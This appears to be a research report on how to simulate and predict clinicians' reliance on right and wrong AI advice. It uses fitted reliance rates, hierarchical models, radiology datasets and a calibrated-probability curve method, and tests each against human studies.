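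A simulated person should give the answers that people give, even if many ethicists would prefer the models' answer. Hosseini and colleagues also found that extended reasoning brought most models' ratings of responsibility closer to people's but did not make their allocations more like people's. A developer who compared only the ratings would have approved a simulation that got the allocations badly wrong.

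The same could happen with AI advice. A language model playing a radiologist might give the same ratings of trust in an AI system as real radiologists, but still accept wrong advice more or less often than they do. In the chest X-ray experiment that varied the stated source of the advice, even real radiologists' ratings were a poor guide to their behaviour.

### The nearest comparison with real doctors

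*Preventive Care Recommendations by Large Language Models* (Avnat, Yanko and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated physicians with real ones, though without any AI advice. In a 2017 survey, 137 American primary care physicians had rated how likely they were to discuss each of 12 or 13 preventive measures with two invented patients. The measures included cancer screening, stopping smoking and a healthier diet. The physicians answered once for a 40-minute visit and once for a visit with only five minutes for prevention.

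The researchers created 137 simulated physicians with a similar mix of age, sex, experience and type of practice. Seven language models played all of them. The models' ranking of the measures correlated with the physicians' at 0.83 on average. Like the physicians, most of the models prioritized more beneficial measures when time was short.

The agreement came mainly from questions that most physicians answered the same way. When at least three-quarters of physicians gave the same answer about whether they would probably discuss a measure, the models agreed with them in 94% of comparisons. When physicians were more divided, agreement was 21%. In the short visits, for example, 38% of physicians said they would probably discuss the lifestyle measures on which they were divided, compared with 9% of the simulated physicians.

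The simulated physicians also differed from each other much less than the real ones did. For the first patient's short visit, the standard deviation of the physicians' ratings was typically 1.39 points on the five-point scale. The median across the groups compared, most of them language models, was 0.55. Changing the age or experience in the description evidently did not make one model's ratings vary like those of 137 different doctors. *Digital twins are funhouse mirrors* (2026) cites earlier studies in which simulated respondents also varied too little and experimental effects were too large. Some researchers hope to solve this with "digital twins", models given detailed information about a particular person.

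Too little variation among simulated doctors would distort a test of AI advice. Suppose wrong advice misleads 35 out of 100 real doctors because some are unsure, some are inexperienced and some trust the system too much. A hundred nearly identical simulated doctors would tend to all resist the advice or all follow it. Researchers would then conclude that the advice was harmless or extremely harmful, and could not tell which doctors needed help.

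### No test on clinicians' reliance

No published study appears to have compared a language model's responses to AI advice with those of real clinicians who saw the same cases and the same advice. SimClinician has no such comparison, and the studies of language models involved lay people, other kinds of decisions, or both. Suitable records exist, such as the 736 decisions by physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study, which include each physician's answer before and after the advice.

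A language model that is simply told to act as a doctor would probably do badly on such a test. To be misled like a doctor, it has to be unsure about the same cases. But in the trial with written patient cases, GPT-4 alone scored far higher than unaided physicians. A model that already knows the diagnosis will reject wrong advice that would have misled many physicians. Telling it to make more mistakes wouldn't ensure that it makes them on the same cases as physicians.

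If the simulated doctor and the AI adviser are the same model, or closely related ones, they will probably tend to make the same mistakes. The simulation would then contain too many opportunities for false confirmation, where the doctor and the AI make the same mistake, and too few for negative consultation, where the AI contradicts a doctor who is right.

The choice of model could also decide a simulation's result. In tests by Lopez and colleagues, a misleading list of diagnoses made GPT-4o much less accurate but hardly affected Gemini 3 Pro. A hospital simulating its doctors might therefore conclude that wrong advice is very dangerous if it used GPT-4o, or almost harmless if it used Gemini 3 Pro. In either case, it would have measured how easily a language model is misled and still would not know whether its own doctors would be misled by wrong advice.

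## How could a simulated clinician be fitted to the measurements and tested?

A hospital that wants to predict its own doctors' mistakes can start with four measured rates and one equation, which is much simpler than using a language model. The equation represents each decision in three steps: the doctor makes an initial judgement, sees the AI advice, and then keeps or changes that judgement.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value | Decisions |
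| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| h | Chance that the initial judgement is right | 0.708 | 521 of 736 |
| k | Chance of keeping a right judgement when the advice is also right | 0.987 | 467 of 473 |
| s | Relative self-reliance: chance of keeping a right judgement when the advice is wrong | 0.646 | 31 of 48 |
| r | Relative AI reliance: chance of adopting right advice after a wrong judgement | 0.643 | 110 of 171 |
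| a | Accuracy of the AI advice | Set by the user | |

The values come from the physicians who used CORA in the study by Chanda and colleagues. The equation is

Final accuracy = h × [a × k + (1 − a) × s] + (1 − h) × a × r

The first of the equation's two products covers right judgements that stay right after the advice, and the second covers wrong judgements that the advice corrects. The equation assumes that the final decision is wrong whenever the doctor and the advice are both wrong.

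Suppose the AI is right 70% of the time. In 1,000 decisions, the physicians have 708 right answers before seeing the advice. They change about 82 of these to wrong answers, nearly always because of wrong advice, and correct about 131 of their 292 mistakes. Their accuracy rises from 70.8% to about 76%.

| AI accuracy | Right answers lost per 1,000 decisions | Mistakes corrected per 1,000 decisions | Final accuracy |
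| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 130 | 94 | 67.2% |
| 58.4% | 110 | 110 | 70.8% |
| 70% | 82 | 131 | 75.8% |
| 90% | 33 | 169 | 84.4% |

When the AI is less than about 58% accurate, its advice does more harm than good. Between 58% and 71%, it helps these physicians even though it is less accurate than they are, but only because they adopt right advice more often than wrong advice (64% against 35%). For doctors who follow both equally often and never drop an answer that matches the AI's, the advice breaks even when the AI is as accurate as they are.

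Simulating these steps becomes worthwhile when the rates differ between doctors, cases or displays. If the rates are the same throughout, the average of thousands of random runs would only reproduce the equation's result.

### Two assumptions that can fail

The equation assumes that the AI is equally accurate on the cases physicians get right and the cases they get wrong, but CORA was right on 90.8% of the questions that physicians had first answered correctly and 79.5% of the others. If the errors had been independent, the physician and CORA would both have been wrong in about 27 of the 736 decisions, but they were both wrong in 44. A simulation that makes the AI's errors independent of the physician's will therefore contain too few chances for false confirmation and too many for negative consultation (65 instead of the actual 48).

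The effect on overall accuracy is smaller. At CORA's accuracy of 87.5%, the equation predicts that the physicians would score 83.3%, while they actually scored 82.6%. The gap could be larger for a weaker AI. The odds that CORA was right were about 2.5 times as high on questions the physicians had answered correctly as on those they had answered incorrectly. With the same overlap, an AI that is 70% accurate would bring the physicians to 74.5% instead of the 75.8% the equation predicts, and the break-even point would rise from 58% to about 62%.

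A developer can measure this overlap without recruiting anyone by running the new AI on cases that doctors have already read unaided. The equation then takes two values of a, one for the cases doctors got right and one for the rest.

The equation also assumes that doctors rely on a bad AI as much as on a good one. RSNA's *AI improves lung cancer detection* describes an experiment in which 30 readers assessed 120 chest X-rays and changed their minds more often with a high-accuracy AI than with a low-accuracy one. According to RSNA, the readers did not know that there were two systems. With fixed rates, the equation predicts slightly fewer changes of mind as the AI's accuracy rises from 50% to 90%, because the AI contradicts fewer right answers. The observed increase therefore suggests that the readers relied more on the better system, perhaps because it marked more plausible spots.

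If doctors become warier of a bad AI, fixed reliance rates exaggerate the harm it does. With an AI that is 40% accurate, the equation predicts that the physicians' accuracy would fall to 63%. If their self-reliance rose to 85% and their AI reliance fell to 40%, their accuracy would fall only to 69%.

A better AI could also make its remaining errors more persuasive. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* describes a study in which ten readers diagnosed 100 chest-imaging cases with advice from two language-model set-ups, one right in 76% of cases and the other in 27%. Readers accepted wrong suggestions more often when the reasons given were higher quality (odds ratio 1.71). In one case, four out of five readers accepted a wrong tumour diagnosis with a persuasive description of the scan. If physicians accepted 35% of wrong advice before an upgrade,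 an odds ratio of 1.71 would raise that to 48%.

So a team can't apply the rates from one AI system to another without checking them. A team with data from only one system should at least vary s and r to see whether its conclusion changes.

### Adding false confirmation

The equation leaves every shared mistake uncorrected. To represent false confirmation, it needs two more quantities. Let q be the chance that doctors would correct their mistake on a second look without advice, and f the share of those corrections that the AI's agreement prevents. The equation then gains a third part:

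Corrected despite agreement = (1 − h) × (1 − a) × q × (1 − f)

With an AI that is 70% accurate, the clinician's first answer and the AI's advice share a mistake in about 88 of every 1,000 decisions. If q is 10%, a second look without advice would correct about nine of these mistakes. If f is 60%, the AI's agreement with the clinician would prevent about five of those nine corrections.

Data on shared mistakes are not enough to estimate q and f separately. The CORA physicians corrected none of their 44 shared mistakes, so q × (1 − f) is probably below 7%. The product could be that low because physicians almost never correct themselves anyway, in which case false confirmation would have almost no effect on their final answers. It could also be that low if they would correct 30% of such mistakes on their own but agreement prevented nine-tenths of those corrections, which would make false confirmation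 a serious problem.

The measurements again lack a second look without advice. To add one, the software would respond to a doctor's wrong answer by choosing at random between advice that repeats it and a request to look again. Results from the group asked only to look again would give q, and the difference between the groups would give f.

Such an experiment would need about 280 wrong answers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in corrections from 10% to 4%. Physicians who get 29% of questions wrong would produce that many in about 1,900 decisions, or 16 questions each for 120 physicians. If the experiment relied on a real AI that shared the physicians' mistakes as rarely as CORA did, it would need about 9,000 decisions.

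Another design gives people several advisers. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) reports an experiment with quiz teams. When a team had started with a wrong answer and one AI had confirmed it, the team failed to take correct advice in 64.5% of cases. This design shows the effect of agreement because a correct alternative is on offer. But the team and the AI that agrees with it outnumber the other adviser two to one, so keeping the answer may be reasonable. A fair test would use the same questions to compare teams that got one correct piece of advice with teams that got the same advice plus a confirmation of their wrong answer.

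### Fitting the rates

Fitting a simulated clinician starts with a record of each decision that includes the clinician, the case, the initial judgement, the advice, the final decision and the correct answer. Published averages are rarely enough because they don't show which clinicians and cases produced the errors. Cenacchi and colleagues set SimClinician's probabilities at 0.7, 0.5 and 0.2 without fitting them to such records.

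Some experiments never record an initial judgement because clinicians see the advice from the start. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) estimates acceptance in these experiments by comparing people who saw the advice with a control group who did not:

Acceptance = (share disagreeing with the AI in the control group − share disagreeing with advice) / share disagreeing in the control group

If 40% of the control group disagree with the AI about a case, and 25% of those who saw its advice do, acceptance is 15 / 40, or 37.5%. The calculation sets negative results to zero. This can mislead when groups are small, because chance makes some results too high and others too low, and raising the negative ones to zero pushes the average up. A simulation should keep the negative values or fit all the cases together.

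#### Differences between clinicians

The CORA study had 46 physicians but only 48 decisions in which wrong advice contradicted a physician's right answer, about one per physician. A physician with one such decision has a measured self-reliance of either 0% (gave in) or 100% (resisted). A simulation that copied these rates would make some doctors always give in to wrong advice and others never do so.

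A hierarchical model avoids this by estimating the average and the spread among clinicians together:

Log-odds of keeping a right answer = average + clinician effect + case effect + display effect

Partial pooling pulls each clinician's estimate towards the average, more strongly when there is less data. If the average counts for as much as ten decisions, a physician who followed wrong advice once gets an estimated 59% chance of resisting it, and one who resisted once gets 68%. The weight of the average should be estimated from the data, but one decision per clinician provides hardly any information about it. This is a good reason to test fewer clinicians and give each of them wrong advice on more cases.

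Differences between cases may matter more than differences between clinicians. *The Impact of Expectation Management and Model Transparency on Radiologists’ Trust* examined how radiologists revised 140 assessments of lung scans after seeing AI output. Differences between radiologists explained about 3% of the variation in whether they changed the nodules they had marked, 20% for changes to the estimated probability of cancer, and 7% for changes to follow-up advice. These estimates are rough because radiologists changed only 12 to 32 of the assessments, depending on the measure. Still, a simulation that gives each doctor a "trusting" or "sceptical" personality and treats all cases alike would probably attribute too much of the variation to doctors and too little to cases.

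Clinician and case effects can also depend on each other. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, misleading AI output nearly halved early-stage radiology residents' accuracy on cancers, while advanced residents did about as well as with correct output. Even with correct output, the early-stage residents gave the correct BI-RADS category for only 44% of cancers but recommended the correct next step for 92%. A model fitted to the categories would therefore make these residents look far more dangerous to patients than one fitted to the next steps.

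#### Carrying the uncertainty through

A rate estimated from 48 decisions is very uncertain, and the result should show that uncertainty. The 95% interval for the CORA physicians' self-reliance runs from 51.0% to 78.4%. As self-reliance increases over that range, the predicted accuracy with a 70% accurate AI rises from 73% to 79%, and the break-even point falls from 66% to 46%. A hospital considering an AI that is 60% accurate on its patients could not tell from these data whether the system would help.

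This calculation varies only one rate. A more complete method is to draw 46 physicians at random from the original 46, allowing repeats, refit all the rates, and recalculate the result. Repeating this a few thousand times gives a range that reflects the uncertainty in every rate.

#### Correcting for planted errors

Experiments contain far more wrong advice than clinics do. The user can partly adjust for this by replacing the experiment's AI error rate in the equation with the clinic's. If the AI is right 98% of the time, the CORA physicians' rates give a final accuracy of 87.8%. Per thousand decisions, they would lose about five right answers to wrong advice and fail to correct about 102 wrong answers despite right advice.

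Doctors may check advice less when errors are rare. If their self-reliance fell from 65% to 30%, they would abandon right answers for wrong advice twice as often, or ten times per thousand cases, but overall accuracy would fall by only half a percentage point. A team that looks only at accuracy would hardly notice, so it should count these negative consultations separately.

Researchers can also plant errors in easy cases, whereas a real AI errs more often on hard ones. A simulation should therefore take the AI's errors from the real system and use the case effect to predict how doctors respond to them.

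### A public data set of radiologists' decisions

To try this on professionals, researchers can use the chest X-ray readings behind the log-odds model. *A Dataset for Understanding Radiologist-Artificial Intelligence Collaboration* (Moehring, Kutwal and colleagues, 2025) describes the public version, Collab-CXR, which covers up to 104 possible findings per patient. Its four conditions are the X-ray alone, with clinical history, with AI predictions, and with both. The radiologists had 22 years of experience on average, and nearly 60% had used AI tools before.

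The data come from three experimental designs:

- In one, each radiologist read 60 patients once, 15 under each condition.
- In another, each radiologist read the same 60 patients under all four conditions, in sessions at least two weeks apart.
- In the last, each radiologist read 50 patients without AI and then read the same patients with it.

The last design is closest to an initial judgement followed by a final decision, but it has no second reading without AI for comparison. The four-session design includes one. A researcher could take cases where a radiologist made a mistake with only the X-ray and the AI made the same mistake. They could then compare how often that radiologist was still wrong when given the history, with and without the AI's advice. Since both readings include the history, the difference in error rates estimates how much the AI's agreement preserves mistakes.

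This comparison seems feasible because Moehring and colleagues found that the radiologists' estimates moved towards the AI's prediction when it was on the screen, but not when the radiologists had seen it only in an earlier session. However, the comparison may understate confirmation bias, because a radiologist who reads a case afresh after two weeks has no answer to defend.

Collab-CXR is large, but a specific question may use only a small part of it. Patel, in *Impact of AI Assistance on Radiologist Follow-up Recommendations in Chest Radiography*, counts 493,710 evaluations and 40,285 decisions about treatment or follow-up. *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (2026) used the data to choose between the AI, a radiologist alone and a radiologist with AI. It kept only two radiographic findings and excluded the conditions with clinical history. This left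 9,540 probability reports, about seven per patient and finding for radiologists alone and about seven for radiologists with AI.

*Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (2024) used empirical Bayes, a method related to hierarchical modeling, to estimate how AI changed the errors of each of 140 radiologists. Even with that many radiologists, the data were too sparse to produce estimates for some radiological findings.

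The click records show when a radiologist zoomed in, changed the contrast or moved a probability slider, so they could help with questions that the final answers can't settle. If radiologists zoom less after the AI reports nothing, a simulation could model reduced searching as a separate step instead of including it in a single rate.

### What override logs can add

Hospital logs usually lack the clinician's initial judgement, but some AI systems check work that the clinician has already entered. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) describes one, AI Consult, which marks history-taking, investigations, diagnosis and treatment as green, yellow or red. The log records the first and last marks in each visit, so it shows whether the clinician resolved the problem. The log also covers clinicians who worked without the system, so it can help estimate how often problems disappear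 without an alert.

Logs of this kind can show how behaviour changes over months, which a one-day experiment can't. Clinicians with AI Consult gradually produced fewer problems for it to flag. The clinicians who left the most red marks unresolved went back to ignoring them towards the end. A simulation with fixed rates would not reproduce either change.

The weak point is establishing the correct answer. Reviewers found diagnostic errors in 46.2% of cases where the last mark for diagnosis was red and 20.5% where it was green. By that count, more than half of the cases with a final red mark had no diagnostic error. But agreement between two human reviewers was only 0.22 to 0.29, depending on the category, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

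Unreliable reference answers make clinicians look less discerning than they are. Suppose clinicians who disagree with the AI follow its advice 64% of the time when it is right and 35% of the time when it is wrong, and the two cases are equally common. If reviewers mislabel which side was right in a fifth of the disagreements, the measured rates become 58% and 41%. A simulation fitted to those rates would understate how well clinicians tell good advice from bad. Hospitals could limit the problem by having several specialists review a random sample of decisions.

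A team could use an experiment to estimate how clinicians respond to right and wrong advice, then use the log for the AI's real error rate, the mix of cases and the change over time.

### Testing the predictions

A model should predict the results of a study that was not used to fit it. The CORA rates can be tested on a pilot study of mammography, *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, which covers 2,760 decisions with an AI that was right in 73% of them. Radiologists were right 61% of the time when they did not consult the AI, so 61% can stand in for h.

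| | Prediction from the CORA rates | Radiologists' accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI consulted | 73% | 65% |
| AI right | 85% | 78% |
| AI wrong | 39% | 28% |

The model's prediction for decisions with AI is 8 points too high. Assuming that the advice changes nothing gives 61%, which is only 4 points too low, so the model does worse than a trivial rule. Assuming that radiologists always accept the advice gives 73%, which is also 8 points too high. The test is rough, because radiologists may have consulted the AI on different kinds of cases.

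The other two rows help to explain why. Allowing for radiologists and AI finding the same cases hard could lower the 39% to 28%, but it would raise the 85% further. These radiologists must therefore have behaved differently from the CORA physicians. If their self-reliance was the same, they adopted only about 35% of the correct advice they needed, compared with 64% for the physicians. Comparing only overall accuracy would not have shown which rate to measure again.

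When no second study exists, a team can hold back part of its own data for testing. Holding back random decisions makes the test too easy, because the same doctors and cases appear in both the fitting and test data. Kovach and colleagues held back all the data from some participants in one test and all the data for some images in another. Their averaging and inertial models predicted average responses better than their log-odds model in both tests, even though the inertial model has one adjustable number and the log-odds model has three.

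They also report a measure called completeness, which compares a model with a trivial rule and with the best prediction the data allow:

Completeness = (error of the trivial rule − error of the model) / (error of the trivial rule − smallest achievable error)

For a simulated clinician, the smallest achievable error could be the error of a replication, in which a new group of doctors repeats the experiment. A score of 1 would then mean that the simulation predicts as well as running the experiment again. The mammography prediction would score below zero.

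If the CORA study were repeated, the results would typically differ from the original by about 1.5 points in final accuracy and 8 points in self-reliance, judging by the width of Chanda's confidence intervals. A simulation that misses self-reliance by 8 points would therefore match the original as closely as a replication would, but mainly because the experiment was too small to measure self-reliance precisely. Only a larger study could show whether one simulation is better than another.

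A doctor's consistency limits how well a simulation can predict their individual decisions. In *Elbow trauma in children*, eight radiologists read the same images twice without AI, and their average agreement with themselves was 0.92. A simulation therefore should not be expected to match a radiologist's next reading perfectly.

A team that will use the simulation to choose between displays should also test how well it predicts the differences between them. A model can predict average accuracy correctly and still be wrong about which display prevents more errors.

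### Predicting without a model of the clinician

The strongest alternative to using rates for switching and keeping is to measure a single curve, V(x), as Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) do in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*. V(x) is the share of decisions that people get right when an AI gives x as the probability of a "yes". They call the curve a sufficient statistic, meaning that it contains everything about people's behaviour that the designer needs. The AI's probabilities must be calibrated, so that when it gives 80%, the correct answer is "yes" eight times out of ten.

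In their experiment, people judged whether statements were true. The table compares V with the accuracy of the AI alone, which answers "true" above 50% and "false" below it.

| Stated probability that the statement is true | People who see it | AI alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 24% | 73% | 76% |
| 57% | 64% | 57% |
| 81% | 79% | 81% |

Over the whole curve, people did better than the AI when the AI's probability was between 33% and 69%. The AI should therefore decide the cases at 24% and 81%, and a person should decide the case at 57%.

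The curve also predicts the effect of untested displays. Suppose a new display shows only three signals, and the middle one covers cases with an average probability of 57%. The method predicts that people will get 64% of these cases right, just as if the display had shown "57%" each time.

This works only if people's responses depend only on the signal's average probability. They can be overconfident, distrust the AI or make less effort when its confidence is high, as long as they respond to a given probability in the same way each time. The assumption can fail if wording or explanations change their response, or if the person and the AI have the same information. Suppose a signal of 50% covers equal numbers of cases to which the AI assigns 0% and 100%. A person with exactly the AI's information will get all of these cases right, but can only guess when the AI's own probability is 50%, even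 though the signal is the same.

#### The test on fact-checkers

To estimate V, the researchers showed 1,501 Americans 30 statements each, along with probabilities from GPT-4o. They then predicted how another group would perform under five policies and tested those predictions on 80,000 decisions.

| Policy | Predicted accuracy | Actual accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People decide everything and see every probability | 73.5% | 72.3% |
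| AI decides when confident; people decide the rest and see the probability | 75.1% | 74.9% |
| AI decides when confident; people decide the rest without case-by-case advice | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| People decide everything without case-by-case advice | 67.3% | 68.9% |
| People decide everything and see one of three probabilities | 73.2% | 72.5% |

The policy in the top row was also the one used to estimate V, so its miss of 1.2 points shows how much a human replication can differ. The four real predictions missed by an average of 0.65 points, less than the replication did. But two of them were fairly easy because the AI decided many of the cases and its accuracy was already known.

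The prediction for three probabilities is more impressive. The curve predicted 73% accuracy for the lowest signal and 79% for the highest, and people scored 73% and 78%. A prediction from their unaided accuracy, assuming that advice has no effect, would have been 61% and 74%.

The largest prediction error, 1.6 points, was for people without case-by-case advice. Agarwal and colleagues think this is probably because the statements on which the AI was confident were also easier for people. The same overlap makes the simple equation inaccurate, though it had little effect here.

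The curve can also be reused when the AI improves. The researchers replaced GPT-4o's probabilities with those of GPT-5.6 Sol, a 2026 model with web access that was right 86.4% of the time. The share of statements that people should decide fell from 45.5% to 13.9%, and the benefit of involving people fell from 2.3 percentage points to 0.4. This analysis needed no new human data, but it assumes that people would respond to Sol's probabilities as they did to GPT-4o's.

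#### Would it work for clinicians?

Nobody has tested the method's predictions on doctors. The fact-checkers were lay people who mostly overrated their own information, while the radiologists who used CheXpert mainly gave the AI too little weight, so a curve measured on one group can't be used for the other. Radiologists and an image-reading AI also look at the same image, so their information may overlap more than when a person uses Google and a model answers from memory.

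Collab-CXR would allow a first test. A researcher could estimate V from the readings with AI, then predict the radiologists' accuracy without it. The radiologists have already done the readings without AI, so the test would need no new doctors. It would also check the prediction that was least accurate for the fact-checkers.

If the method passes, a simulated clinician would add little to decisions about which yes-or-no cases to leave to the AI, when to hide the AI's probability, and how finely to display it. The method would take less work, and researchers can also use it to weigh missed disease more heavily than false alarms if they estimate a curve for that outcome.

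A simulation is still useful when the response depends on more than a probability, such as when the AI gives a written explanation, the doctor answers before the AI, or a language model reads the doctor's opinion first. It can also follow how reliance changes over months. And it can separate negative consultations from false confirmations, which V can't do because it records only whether the final decision was right. But a simulation needs data on each of these. For example, an experiment without explanations can't show how doctors respond to them.

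The team with 24 versions to test could combine the two approaches. It could measure V with doctors for each of the six combinations of display and timing, then calculate the results at each of the four error rates. In the versions where doctors answer before seeing the advice, it could also record their initial judgements and use them to fit a simulation of how the mistakes arise.
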